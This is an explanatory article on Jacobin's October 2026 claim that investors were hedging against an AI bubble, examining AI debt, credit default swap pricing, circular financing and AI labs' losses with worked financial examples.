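# Jacobin's October 2026 report that major investors are hedging against an AI bubble

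## What did Jacobin report?

On October 23, 2026, the American socialist magazine Jacobin published *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI*, an article by the journalist Branko Marcetic. Marcetic argues that large investors had begun moving their money to protect themselves from the collapse of an artificial intelligence (AI) bubble, and that this is better evidence of a bubble than anything commentators say.

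Much of the boom consists of a handful of companies building data centers, which house the specialized chips that run AI models. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle expected about $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, several times what they invested in 2021, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper on Vanderbilt University's website. Capital expenditure is spending on things that last, such as buildings and machines. Investors call these five companies hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centers. A neocloud is a newer company, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out AI chips and borrows heavily to buy them.

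People who say there is an AI bubble mean that share prices and lending tied to AI are higher than the industry's future profits can justify, and so will fall sharply. AI could still be very useful even if they are right. Internet shares crashed in 2000, but the internet went on to change most industries.

Marcetic doubts the technology as well as the prices. A month before the October article, Marcetic wrote Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), about the havoc that AI is already causing in society. According to its photo caption, exaggerated claims about AI led to its use in war and health care before it was ready. Marcetic therefore already thought the industry was overselling its product, which is a good reason to check the October article's claims about investors against the financial press.

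### The argument

The following account of the argument is based on the parts of the article that Jacobin shows without a login, which are the headline and summary, a photo caption and the three opening paragraphs.

Marcetic opens by charging that the industry seems to rest on "artificially inflated hopes and bad accounting," then lists critics' existing complaints. Most of the flagship AI firms lose a great deal of money. They have raised prices to try to break even, and business customers have responded by holding back on their use of AI. Many of the huge investments that companies announce as proof of strong demand are circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. For example, a chipmaker might buy a stake in an AI lab that then buys its chips, so the chipmaker can report a large sale that it partly funded itself.

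Marcetic links to a Substack newsletter for the losses, and to Forbes and the South China Morning Post for the complaints about prices and customers. For circular financing, he links to a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Whether the complaints hold depends on the companies' accounts. Marcetic adds a claim about how markets reacted to them.

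Marcetic writes that people had long voiced concerns about an AI bubble in newspapers, blogs, social media posts and podcasts, but that these concerns were "completely unreflected in the markets" while the boom carried on. Now, according to Marcetic, the worries finally seem to have reached investors' thinking. Jacobin makes the claim more bluntly in a photo caption, which says that the math behind AI firms' business model and projections does not add up, and that we know this because people with money on the line, including investors, bond traders and insurers, are acting like it.

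That caption makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that these people have changed what they do with their money, which trading records and company statements can confirm or refute. The second is that their conduct shows the math is wrong. Their conduct doesn't prove this, because investors can be wrong with their own money, and some buy protection against events they think unlikely, as homeowners do with fire insurance. It is still more persuasive than a columnist's prediction, because an investor who buys protection against a crash that never comes loses the price of the protection, while a columnist who wrongly predicts a crash loses little.

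### Why bond traders matter

A share is a part of a company's ownership. Its holder has a claim on the company's profits but no promise of getting back what they paid for it, so the price can multiply or go to zero. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company pays interest on it and repays the original sum, the principal, on a set date.

Bondholders judge AI companies differently from shareholders. According to Axios' *Tech giants swing from AI darlings to debt doubts* (2025), debt investors don't need "moonshot returns" and only want confidence that they will get their principal back with interest. The holder of an Oracle bond earns no more than the agreed interest even if AI earns ten times what anyone expected, but may lose most of the money if Oracle fails. Bond traders therefore have little reason to share the excitement about AI and plenty of reason to think about failure.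 When they see more risk, they demand a higher return.

Until recently they had less cause to think about AI, because the big technology companies paid for it out of their own earnings. But in 2025, companies including Meta, Google and Oracle issued $121 billion of investment-grade bonds (bonds that rating agencies consider fairly safe), up from $17 billion the year before, according to Bank of America figures that Axios reported. The shift toward debt continued through 2026. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a BIS bulletin published four days after Marcetic's article, reported that companies were financing a rising share of AI infrastructure with long-term debt and through complex arrangements that stay off their balance sheets.

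Lenders can also buy a credit default swap (CDS), a contract that pays the buyer if a named borrower defaults, in return for regular payments. Traders quote the yearly price, called the spread, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). In November 2025 five-year protection on Oracle cost 80 basis points, the most in about two years, according to Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* (2025). At that price, protecting $10 million of Oracle's debt would cost $80,000 a year.

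### Had markets ignored the doubts until October 2026?

Ten months before Marcetic wrote "until now," Jacobin had already reported that Wall Street had begun to guard against an AI crash. In December 2025, the magazine's *Wall Street Is Starting to Short AI* reported that the volume of credit default swaps tied to US technology giants had risen 90% since early September. At the start of 2025, that volume had reportedly been "thin to nonexistent."

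The 90% figure comes from the Financial Times, which took it from DTCC, a company that keeps records of derivatives trades. Wealth Professional's *Investors love the AI upside and pay up to guard the downside* gives that origin and explains that trading had been thin because technology giants were funding AI from cash and earnings, so few people needed insurance on their debt. This makes the figure somewhat weaker evidence of fear. When companies borrow more, lenders have more debt to insure, so CDS trading can grow even if nobody thinks any single company has become riskier. A 90% rise in a small market may also leave it small. The price of CDS is better evidence of fear than the volume, and the price for Oracle had also risen.

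Other reports from the same months agree on the timing:

- Lisa Shalett, the chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, said in October 2025 that Oracle's CDS spreads were on her opening screen every morning. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues*, quote the remark.
- By mid-November a 30-year Oracle bond had lost about 8% since its October peak and traded at 65 cents on the dollar, according to Axios. That implies a peak of only about 71 cents, so most of the discount was there before the autumn and need not have much to do with AI.
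- On November 20, Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) described Oracle's swaps as the market's preferred way to guard against a reversal of the AI boom or to bet on one. The reasons it gave were Oracle's heavy AI spending, its central place in a web of deals, and credit grades weaker than those of Microsoft or Alphabet.
- Weekly trading in Oracle's CDS had tripled over the course of 2025, as Gizmodo reported from the Financial Times.

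Oracle comes up in all of these, so they are better evidence of worry about one heavily indebted company than about the whole industry. But the share market also had AI-related selloffs, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (February 2026) reviewed about a year of them. Fear of a bubble set off some, and news of cheaper competition from China set off others.

A weaker version of "until now" holds up. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) observed in *Financing the AI boom*, another BIS bulletin, that share prices had run far ahead of debt market pricing, meaning that shareholders as a group were still much more optimistic than lenders. Marcetic also has good grounds for saying that the doubts had not slowed the boom, since the hyperscalers planned to spend some $700 billion in 2026. The evidence fits a worry that took hold among lenders in autumn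 2025, with occasional scares among shareholders, better than it fits a sudden change of mood a year later. A separate and more interesting question is whether the worry then grew much stronger in autumn 2026.

Marcetic's picture of who the doubters were needs a similar correction, because they included central bankers as well as pundits. SiliconANGLE's *New reports add to concerns about potential AI bubble* (2025) reported that the Bank of England warned on October 8, 2025 that a "sharp market correction" had become more likely, in part because valuations of AI-focused technology companies looked stretched. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) reported that the BIS used its annual report in June 2026 to warn that an AI bust could disrupt credit markets as badly as the 2008 financial crisis did. The BIS also raised circular financing in that report, and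 the Jacobin article's own link on the subject leads to a central bankers' institution. Marcetic's contrast between talk and money still applies to central bankers, because they do not trade on their own warnings the way investors do.

### Hedging, selling out and betting on a fall

The two Jacobin articles also describe the investors' behavior differently. In October 2026 Jacobin wrote that investors were trying to protect themselves. In December 2025 it wrote that they were "shorting" Oracle and Meta, called a CDS "a form of short," and concluded that more and more investors were betting on an eventual crash. The December article also quotes an anonymous credit executive who says these trades are meant to "create a hedge." An investor who hedges against a crash may hold the opposite opinion from one who bets on it.

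For an investor who has become uneasy about owning $10 million of AI shares, the simplest response is to sell them all. The investor then has $10 million in cash and no longer gains or loses money when AI share prices change.

Hedging means keeping the shares and taking a second position that offsets losses on them. One way is to buy put options, which give the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose an investor with $10 million of shares pays $700,000 (an invented price) for puts that give the right to sell them all for $9 million at any time in the next year. If the shares fall by 40%, to $6 million, the investor can still sell them for $9 million and has $8.3 million after the cost of the puts. If the shares rise by 40%, the investor lets the puts expire and has $13.3 million after that cost.

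To bet on a fall, the investor has to profit when prices drop. One way is to sell the $10 million of shares and then sell short another $10 million, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. If the shares fall 40%, buying them back costs $6 million and the investor gains $4 million. If they rise 40%, it costs $14 million and the investor loses $4 million. If they double, the investor loses the whole $10 million, and any further rise adds to the loss.

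What the investor has at the end of the year, leaving out interest, taxes and the fee for borrowing shares:

| Choice | Shares fall 40% | Shares stay level | Shares rise 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $6.0 million | $10.0 million | $14.0 million |
| Sell out | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Hedge with puts | $8.3 million | $9.3 million | $13.3 million |
| Sell, then short $10 million | $14.0 million | $10.0 million | $6.0 million |

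The hedged investor still does best when AI shares go up. Someone who expected a crash with any confidence would not hedge, since selling the shares is free in this example and leaves more money after a fall. Hedging suits someone who wants to stay in the market but cannot afford the worst-case loss. Of the three, only the short seller profits from a crash.

Investors can use a credit default swap (CDS) either to hedge or to bet. A bank that has lent money to Oracle and buys a CDS on Oracle is hedging, because the payout would replace money that Oracle owes it. A fund that would lose nothing if Oracle defaulted is betting if it buys the same contract. Both purchases add to trading volume, so the 90% rise that Jacobin reported in December 2025 includes an unknown mix of hedges and bets.

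## Why do investors fear losses on AI?

In autumn 2026 lenders feared that companies had borrowed too much to build data centers and would not earn enough from them to repay the debt. Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading*, a summary of an October 2026 Financial Times report, attributes the rising price of default protection to heavy debts, large sums that depend on a few companies, and doubts that the data centers will be profitable.

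### How the boom came to run on debt

In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues predicted that the companies' building plans would outgrow their earnings and force them to borrow. Hedgeweek reported that companies raised an estimated $466 billion of AI-related debt between January and mid-October 2026, compared with $101 billion in the same period of 2025. That is roughly the pace Morgan Stanley predicted in June, when it forecast more than $570 billion for the full year, according to San Diego Sun's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*.

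The more than fourfold jump partly reflects a low starting point. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean-language article on circular financing, reports that Morgan Stanley had counted about $450 billion of AI-related bonds by early September 2026, twice the total for all of 2025. That puts the 2025 total near $225 billion. If these counts cover the same kinds of debt, which they may not, companies raised more than half of the 2025 total in the last ten or eleven weeks of the year. Lenders would then have been buying a lot of new AI debt just as they began to worry about it.

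The safety of the debt depends on where each borrower will get the money to repay it. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have large businesses in advertising, online shopping and cloud computing. Alphabet, for example, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. If their AI spending were wasted, their shareholders would suffer, but the companies could probably still repay their lenders. Oracle also has a large software business, but its credit ratings are lower. CoreWeave's income is mostly rent for AI chips, so its lenders depend directly on demand for AI computing. By October, some of its bonds had fallen to distressed prices, meaning investors seriously doubted they would be repaid in full.

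SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, borrowed instead to invest in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It sold bonds in September and used the money for a final $10 billion payment to OpenAI on October 1, as Lee recounts. SoftBank must repay its bondholders even if its OpenAI shares lose value.

A hyperscaler can also get a new data center without taking out a loan itself. A separate company borrows the money, builds the data center and rents it to the hyperscaler for many years. The loan appears in that company's accounts, but the hyperscaler has promised the rent that will pay it off. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a BIS article from March 2026, calls this "shadow borrowing" because the promise works much like a debt. Much of the money comes from insurers and private credit funds, which lend to companies directly, as banks do. Banks also give the separate companies loans to draw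 on.

The BIS article describes several ways trouble could spread through these arrangements. The separate company may have to refinance a loan when lenders are charging more interest. Private credit funds may lend less in bad times. A company that guaranteed the debt may suddenly have to pay it.

The promised rent may also be less certain than it looks. According to The Next Web, the BIS said in its June 2026 annual report that these long leases have exit clauses, which let a hyperscaler stop paying rent early. Leaving early protects the hyperscaler's shareholders if demand for AI disappoints, but it leaves the data center's lenders looking for a new tenant when few companies want the space.

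### What a data center has to earn

Suppose a company builds a data center for $10 billion. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The chips cost $6 billion, and the building and its power equipment cost $4 billion. The company puts in $2 billion of its own money and borrows $8 billion at 7% interest. Its yearly costs are:

- $560 million of interest
- $1.2 billion for the chips' loss of value, if they are worth nothing after five years
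- $200 million for the building's loss of value, if it lasts 20 years
- $400 million for electricity, staff and repairs

The data center therefore has to earn $2.36 billion in rent each year for the company to break even. The loss of value isn't a cash expense, but the company has to set that amount aside. Otherwise it will have worthless chips after five years and still owe $8 billion.

Suppose the company expects $2.6 billion of rent. It would then make $240 million a year, a 12% return on its own $2 billion. The table shows how that changes if the plan goes worse or better than expected.

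| Case | Yearly rent | Yearly costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $2.60 billion | $2.36 billion | $240 million profit |
| Interest rate is 10% | $2.60 billion | $2.60 billion | zero |
| Rental price is 20% lower | $2.08 billion | $2.36 billion | $280 million loss |
| Both of these | $2.08 billion | $2.60 billion | $520 million loss |
| Chips last only three years | $2.60 billion | $3.16 billion | $560 million loss |
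| Rental price is 20% higher | $3.12 billion | $2.36 billion | $760 million profit |

If the rental price falls by 20%, the company can still pay its interest, so its lenders may not notice a problem for years. But over five years it loses $1.4 billion of the $2 billion it put in. If the price falls by 30%, the five-year loss is $2.7 billion, which exceeds the company's investment and leaves its lenders $700 million short.

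Much of the danger comes from the debt. If the company had paid the whole $10 billion itself, it would owe no interest and would still make $280 million a year after a 20% fall in rent. That would be a poor return on $10 billion, but the company would not be heading for default.

Higher interest rates hurt companies that are about to build data centers, and companies whose loans come due before their data centers have paid for themselves. They don't affect existing fixed-rate loans.

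The same arithmetic also supports the optimists' case. If the rental price rises by 20%, the company earns 38% a year on its own money. If the chips stay useful for eight years, the company's costs fall by $450 million a year. The lenders collect $560 million in either case.

### How circular financing works

Data centers need tenants, and some of the biggest are AI labs, the companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI. A lab that loses money has to pay for its computing with money from investors, and some of those investors are its own suppliers. With invented round numbers, a deal might go like this:

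1. A chipmaker pays $10 billion for a stake in an AI lab.
2. The lab uses the $10 billion to buy chips from the chipmaker.
3. The chipmaker spends $4 billion on making the chips, and reports $10 billion of sales and a $6 billion profit.

The $10 billion has returned to the chipmaker, which has spent $4 billion of cash and owns a stake in the lab. The two companies may have announced a $10 billion investment and a $10 billion order, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

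If the lab then wins enough customers for the stake to triple in value, the chipmaker has made a very good deal. If the lab fails, the stake is worthless, and the chipmaker has lost a large customer as well as $4 billion on a deal it first reported as a $6 billion profit. Its shareholders therefore risk seeing its sales and the value of its investments fall at the same time.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has built up a lot of this exposure. Its stakes in other companies grew from $35.1 billion in late January 2026 to $93.9 billion in late July, according to quarterly reports that Lee cites, though some of that growth may come from rising share prices rather than new purchases. In August Nvidia also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for an OpenAI affiliate, so it may have to pay if OpenAI can't. The guarantee is tied to a planned data center in Ohio where Nvidia will be the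 only chip supplier.

SoftBank is also on both sides of the Ohio deal. It invests in OpenAI, which will pay rent to the SoftBank-affiliated energy company developing the site.

Outsiders find it hard to see how much risk each company has taken on. The BIS wrote in its annual report that companies typically disclose the terms of such deals poorly, "with risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times," as quoted by The Next Web. Pledging an asset means agreeing that the lender can take it if the borrower doesn't repay. Suppose a company pledges $6 billion of chips for a $5 billion loan, then pledges the same chips to another lender for $4 billion. Each lender thinks its loan is safe, but if the company fails, the two lenders have claims of $9 billion on chips worth at most $6 billion.

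### How much AI investment is circular?

The best count comes from the BIS bulletin that Jacobin links to. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, started with 1,246 AI companies, from chipmakers to app developers, and found 972 investment relationships among them between 2021 and 2025. They call a relationship circular if the two companies also did business with each other as supplier and customer at any point in those five years. They found that:

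- 55.2% of the money invested in AI companies came from deals that involved other AI companies as investors.
- 28.7% of the money in AI companies' own investment deals went to other AI companies.
- 46.4% of AI-to-AI investment was circular by value, but only 16.1% by number of deals, so the largest deals were much more likely to be circular.
- In 64% of cases the investor supplied the company it invested in, as in the chipmaker example. Other investors were customers that funded a supplier, or companies that bought from each other.

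The circular share of all the money invested in AI companies is better estimated at about 26% (55.2% multiplied by 46.4%), not 55.2%. Even 26% may be too high, because the bulletin's method counts a whole funding round as circular if one AI company investing in it also trades with the target. If a chipmaker put $1 billion into a customer's $20 billion round, the full $20 billion would count. The data also don't show whether a company spent an investor's money on that investor's products.

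For the largest deals, then, Jacobin's complaint about circular financing is fair.

Circular deals can make good business sense. Frost and colleagues point out that a supplier sees how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast that customer is growing, so it may judge the customer better than a bank can. A company may also invest in a supplier to secure a scarce input. But they warn that these relationships make the industry less transparent and create risks for the wider economy. According to Lee, they cite the precedent of the telecom bubble of 2000, when equipment makers lent telecom companies the money to buy their equipment.

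Lee reports that regulators are worried too, and that in September 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the circular structure of AI finance could make losses larger. The size of any losses depends mainly on whether the AI labs can earn enough from customers outside that structure.

### Do the AI labs lose money?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both published or leaked results for the third quarter of 2026 shortly after Jacobin's article. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, compares them:

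| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | -109% | 15% |

The operating margin is profit or loss as a share of revenue, so OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar it took in. Adjusted figures leave out some costs. OpenAI leaves out the shares it gives its staff, which came to another $2.6 billion, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Including those shares, the loss was about $13.5 billion. Anthropic made an adjusted profit, and its operating loss was only about 3% of revenue.

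Jacobin's complaint that most of the flagship AI firms are "grossly unprofitable" fits OpenAI very well but not Anthropic. It also doesn't fit Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta, which all make large profits, although mostly from selling AI chips or from older businesses.

The revenue figures aren't quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method records $100 of revenue and OpenAI's records $80. Anthropic's lead is therefore somewhat smaller than it looks.

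Whether OpenAI is getting closer to a profit depends on how fast its revenue grows. From the second quarter to the third, its revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion. But revenue grew faster in percentage terms, by 49% against 24% for costs. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would roughly break even a year later, after losing nearly $29 billion more. In the second quarter, however, its revenue grew by only 18%. At that rate, with costs still rising by 24% a quarter, its losses would keep growing.

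Investors also have reason to doubt the company's projections. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Annualized revenue is revenue from a short recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above actual sales. Advertising, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in February 2026, was on course in August to bring in $1 billion a year, far too little to close the gap.

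### Are prices rising and customers cutting back?

For OpenAI, the latest results contradict Jacobin's complaint about prices and customers. Dina attributes OpenAI's third-quarter growth partly to "aggressive price cuts", new models and a push into AI agents. 金融界 reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its business sales doubled that quarter and now bring in more than half of its revenue.

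When a company cuts its prices and its revenue still rises by almost half, its customers are probably buying much more. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, also grew by almost half. Its growth has slowed sharply, from 144% in the previous quarter, but slower growth doesn't mean that customers are cutting back.

The complaint may still be true of some customers. The Forbes article that Jacobin cites on rising prices dates from June 2026, before the quarter in which OpenAI cut its prices. The Next Web reported that AI companies were moving around the same time to metered pricing, which charges customers for how much they use. A business charged this way can face a much larger bill even though each task has become cheaper, and might then tell its staff to use AI less. The labs' total revenue doesn't show how many businesses did this, only that other customers' spending more than made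 up for it.

Cheaper AI can hurt the people who paid for the data centers. In the invented example, a 20% fall in the rental price turned a 12% return into a loss. If labs keep cutting their prices, they will want to pay less for computing too, unless more efficient models let them serve many more customers with the same chips. Lenders need usage to grow faster than prices fall, as it did at OpenAI in the third quarter.

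### Can the data centers pay for themselves?

In the example, a $10 billion data center needed $2.36 billion of rent a year. At the same ratio, the roughly $700 billion that five hyperscalers planned to invest in 2026 would need about $165 billion of rent a year, and that is for only one year's construction. OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $108 billion a year by the third quarter, and they need some of that for salaries and other costs.

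This comparison is too harsh on the hyperscalers, because the labs are only some of their customers. The hyperscalers also rent computing to other businesses and use AI in their own products, such as search and advertising. The labs are also growing fast, and if their revenue grew by another 48% in each of the next two quarters, it would pass $230 billion a year. If it stopped growing, much of the new construction would probably lose money. The build-out is a bet on several more years of rapid growth, and the growth so far makes it reasonable for companies that can afford the loss if they are wrong.

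But growing demand doesn't guarantee profits if too many companies compete to meet it. Fortune (2026) reports that BIS economists modeled AI investment using contest theory, which studies rivals who spend money to win a prize. In their model, the industry's total gain after costs shrinks as competition pushes spending up, and in bad scenarios it turns into a loss.

A textbook model of a contest shows how investors could lose money on AI even if the technology works. Suppose that companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and that each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. With two companies, each does best by spending $25 billion, and their combined profit is $50 billion. With five, each does best by spending $16 billion, or $80 billion in total, and their combined profit is only $20 billion. If the market then turns out to be worth $60 billion, the two companies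 together still gain $10 billion, but the five together lose $20 billion, even though each spent sensibly given what it knew. AI could likewise be a useful product that earns poor returns for most of the companies that paid to build it.

Fortune also reports the BIS's warning that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing" and a long slump in investment. Companies that need new loans to replace old ones would be in the most trouble.

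### Is dearer credit a healthy sign?

Ed Yardeni, an economist who runs an investment research firm, sees the higher cost of borrowing as good news. On October 17, after a week of heavy losses in AI shares, Yardeni (2026) argued in *US MARKET CALL* that bond investors were doing a good job of deciding which AI companies should get money. They were charging more to riskier borrowers, such as CoreWeave and Oracle. He expects this to "deflate the AI bubble without bursting it." If some borrowers fail anyway, he expects the richest AI companies and the government to deal with the damage, because they have too much at stake. He doubts that any of this will cause a recession.

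The first part of the argument is sound. At 10% interest the data center in the example makes no profit, so a sensible company wouldn't build it. If lenders stop enough weak projects, there will be less spare capacity later, and rents will hold up better for everyone else. It would be a much worse sign if lenders charged CoreWeave the same rate as Alphabet.

Yardeni also doubts that higher borrowing costs will slow investment much, because shortages of workers and materials and opposition from local residents had already slowed construction. That makes it less clear how higher borrowing costs would deflate the bubble. They could do so by shifting construction from weak companies to strong ones, which would help lenders but leave the industry with about as many data centers to fill.

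Robert Dafforn, chief investment officer of Polus Capital, which invests in the debt of troubled companies, is less confident that the damage would be limited to the weak borrowers. He warned that heavy debts and interconnected financing across the AI industry could amplify losses if those borrowers get into difficulty, according to Hedgeweek. The disagreement is largely about how the links between companies would affect losses in a crisis. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI, for instance, means a very profitable company may step in if OpenAI can't pay, as Yardeni would expect. But it also means trouble at OpenAI could cost Nvidia up to $105 billion, probably when its chip sales were also falling.

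Yardeni also calls the boom a bubble, but disagrees with Jacobin about how it will end. Yardeni expects a gentle ending that still allows for some defaults, so someone who has lent money to CoreWeave could agree with that forecast and still want insurance.

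## How do credit default swaps work, and what did their prices show?

When Jacobin published its article on October 23, 2026, insuring the debt of several large technology companies cost more than ever before. On October 19, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost $322,000 a year, up from $144,000 at the start of 2026. None of these companies had defaulted or signaled that it might, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026), a Reuters explainer.

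### What the contract covers

The buyer and seller of a CDS agree on an amount of debt to cover and an end date, most often five years away. The borrower normally has no part in the deal. The buyer pays a premium every quarter until the end date or until the borrower defaults, whichever comes first.

"Default" has a narrow meaning in these contracts. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *CDS Indices Primer* (2025) lists bankruptcy and failure to pay as the most common triggers for corporate borrowers. Neither a collapse in the share price nor a lower credit rating triggers a payout. Standard North American contracts also exclude restructuring, in which a troubled borrower gets easier terms from its lenders. If CoreWeave persuaded its lenders to accept less interest, buyers of protection on its debt would probably get nothing, even though the lenders had lost money.

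Each contract also names one legal entity. The companies that borrow to build data centers for hyperscalers are separate entities, so a CDS on Meta wouldn't normally pay out if one of Meta's data center landlords defaulted. A fund that has lent to such a landlord can still buy protection on Meta, but it is relying on the two companies getting into trouble together.

After a possible default, a committee of dealers and investors decides whether the event triggers a payout. If it does, an auction of the borrower's bonds sets the recovery, the share of face value that the bonds are still worth. If they sell for 40 cents on the dollar, someone who sold $10 million of protection pays the face value minus the recovery, or $6 million. A buyer who owns $10 million of the bonds can sell them for $4 million and get the full $10 million back, minus the cost of the protection. A buyer who owns no bonds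 gains $6 million minus that cost.

These auctions became standard in 2009. Before then, many protection buyers had to hand over bonds to get paid. If there was more protection on a company than there were bonds, buyers had to compete for the bonds after a default, which could push up their price. With an auction, every contract pays out at the same recovery value.

### Why CoreWeave protection cost $1.82 million upfront

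On October 20, 2026, Hedgeweek reported that the five-year spread on CoreWeave was about 1,090 basis points. For $10 million of protection, buyers had to pay $1.82 million upfront and then $125,000 a quarter, rather than the $1.09 million a year that the spread suggests.

This odd arrangement exists because contracts have to be easy to cancel out. Before 2009, buyers locked in the spread on the day they bought and paid it for as long as the contract ran. S&P Dow Jones Indices gives the example of an investor who buys protection at 141 basis points and, after the spread has risen, sells the same amount at 400. If the borrower defaults, the two payouts cancel out. Until then the investor collects the difference of 259 basis points a year. But that income stops at default, so the investor can't know how much profit the trade has made.

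Credit default swaps on North American companies have carried a fixed premium of either 100 or 500 basis points since 2009, when *CDS Big Bang* set out the change. The buyer and seller settle the rest of the price in cash at the start. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) still lists those two premiums in the settings for its standard pricing model.

The CoreWeave contract had the higher premium. On $10 million, 500 basis points is $500,000 a year, or $125,000 a quarter. The market price was 1,090 basis points, so the fixed premium fell short by 590 basis points, or $590,000 a year. The upfront payment compensates the seller for that shortfall:

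upfront payment = (spread − fixed premium) × amount covered × expected years of payments

Five years of payments at $590,000 a year would total $2.95 million, but the buyer stops paying if CoreWeave defaults. CoreWeave's spread implies a high enough chance of default that a buyer can expect to pay for only about 3.3 years. Later payments are also worth less than payments made today, which lowers the figure to about 3.0 years at an assumed interest rate of 4%. A five-year contract bought in October 2026 runs until December 2031, and the extra two months raise the figure to about 3.08. Multiplying 3.08 by $590,000 gives the reported $1.82 million.

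The split changes who loses from an early default. The table compares a buyer's total payments, excluding interest, with what they would have been under the old system.

| What happens to CoreWeave | $1.82 million upfront plus $500,000 a year | $1.09 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults after one year | $2.32 million | $1.09 million |
| Defaults after three years | $3.32 million | $3.27 million |
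| Survives five years | $4.32 million | $5.45 million |

A buyer who owned no CoreWeave bonds would make $3.68 million if the company defaulted after one year and bondholders recovered 40% of face value, but would lose $4.32 million if the company survived.

This protection is also expensive. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose as high as 16% in mid-October, according to the Swedish news report *Wall Street köper skydd mot AI-krasch* (Colliander, 2026). Its CDS spread peaked at about 11.4% around the same time. A lender who bought both the bond and the protection at those prices would have kept about 4.6% a year, not much more than the 4% assumed above for safe lending. Someone who wants full protection for five years might as well sell the bond and buy government debt. Protection is more useful to a lender who wants cover for a few months, or to a bank that can't easily sell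 a loan. Banks often need the borrower's consent to transfer a loan but not to hedge it, as S&P Dow Jones Indices points out.

The upfront payment is small for stronger companies. Meta's spread reached 108 basis points in October, so with a fixed premium of 100 basis points, a buyer of $10 million of protection would pay about $35,000 upfront and $100,000 a year. When the spread is below the fixed premium, the seller pays the buyer upfront.

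### From a price to a chance of default

A seller who covers many similar companies can work out how many defaults the premiums would pay for. At Oracle's spread of 322 basis points, the seller collects $3.22 a year for every $100 of debt. With a 40% recovery, each default costs the seller $60 per $100. The seller breaks even if about 5.4% of the companies default each year, because 5.4% of $60 is roughly $3.22. In general:

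yearly default rate = spread / (1 − recovery)

Over five years it's tempting to multiply 5.4% by five, which gives 27%. That is slightly too high, because a company that defaults in the first year can't default again in the second. If the yearly rate applies only to the companies still standing, and stays constant, then:

chance of default within T years = 1 − exp(−rate × T)

Here exp is the exponential function. For Oracle, the rate times five years is 0.268, and exp(−0.268) is 0.765, so the chance of survival is 76.5% and the chance of default is about 24%. Goodman's *Derivative Securities* (2010), a set of New York University lecture notes, derives both formulas.

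The results are market-implied probabilities. They usually exceed the true chance of default because sellers also charge for bearing risk. Goodman warns against using them as predictions.

The table applies the formulas to spreads from October 2026. The last column gives the probabilities that *Taking a position* (2025), an article in the financial trade magazine IFR, reported in early December 2025.

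| Company | Spread in basis points | Date in October 2026 | Implied chance of default within five years | The same in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,090 | about the 20th | 60% | 48% |
| Oracle | 322 | the 19th | 24% | 10% |
| SpaceX | 226 | about the 19th | 17% | not yet traded |
| Meta | 108 | high for the month | 9% | 5% |
| Nvidia | 101 | high for the month | 8% | 4% |

CoreWeave has by far the highest figure, but traders already thought it risky in 2025. Oracle's more than doubled.

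These percentages depend heavily on the recovery rate. ISDA's model assumes 40% for ordinary North American corporate debt, and S&P Dow Jones Indices calls recovery "at best an estimate" for companies that are unlikely to default. The next table keeps the spreads fixed and varies the recovery rate.

| Company | 20% recovery | 40% recovery | 60% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 49% | 60% | 74% |
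| Oracle | 18% | 24% | 33% |
| Meta | 7% | 9% | 13% |

For a given premium, a higher expected recovery implies a higher chance of default. If lenders expect to get most of their money back, each default costs the seller less, so the same premium would pay for more defaults.

This may explain why published figures differ. Colliander cites a Reuters calculation that a spread of 1,000 basis points corresponds to a 64% risk of default within five years. The simple formula gives 57% with a 40% recovery and 63% with a 50% recovery. *2008年再现？* (赵, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the CDS boom, gives about 63% for a spread of 1,117 basis points, while the formula gives 61% with a 40% recovery. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about recovery.

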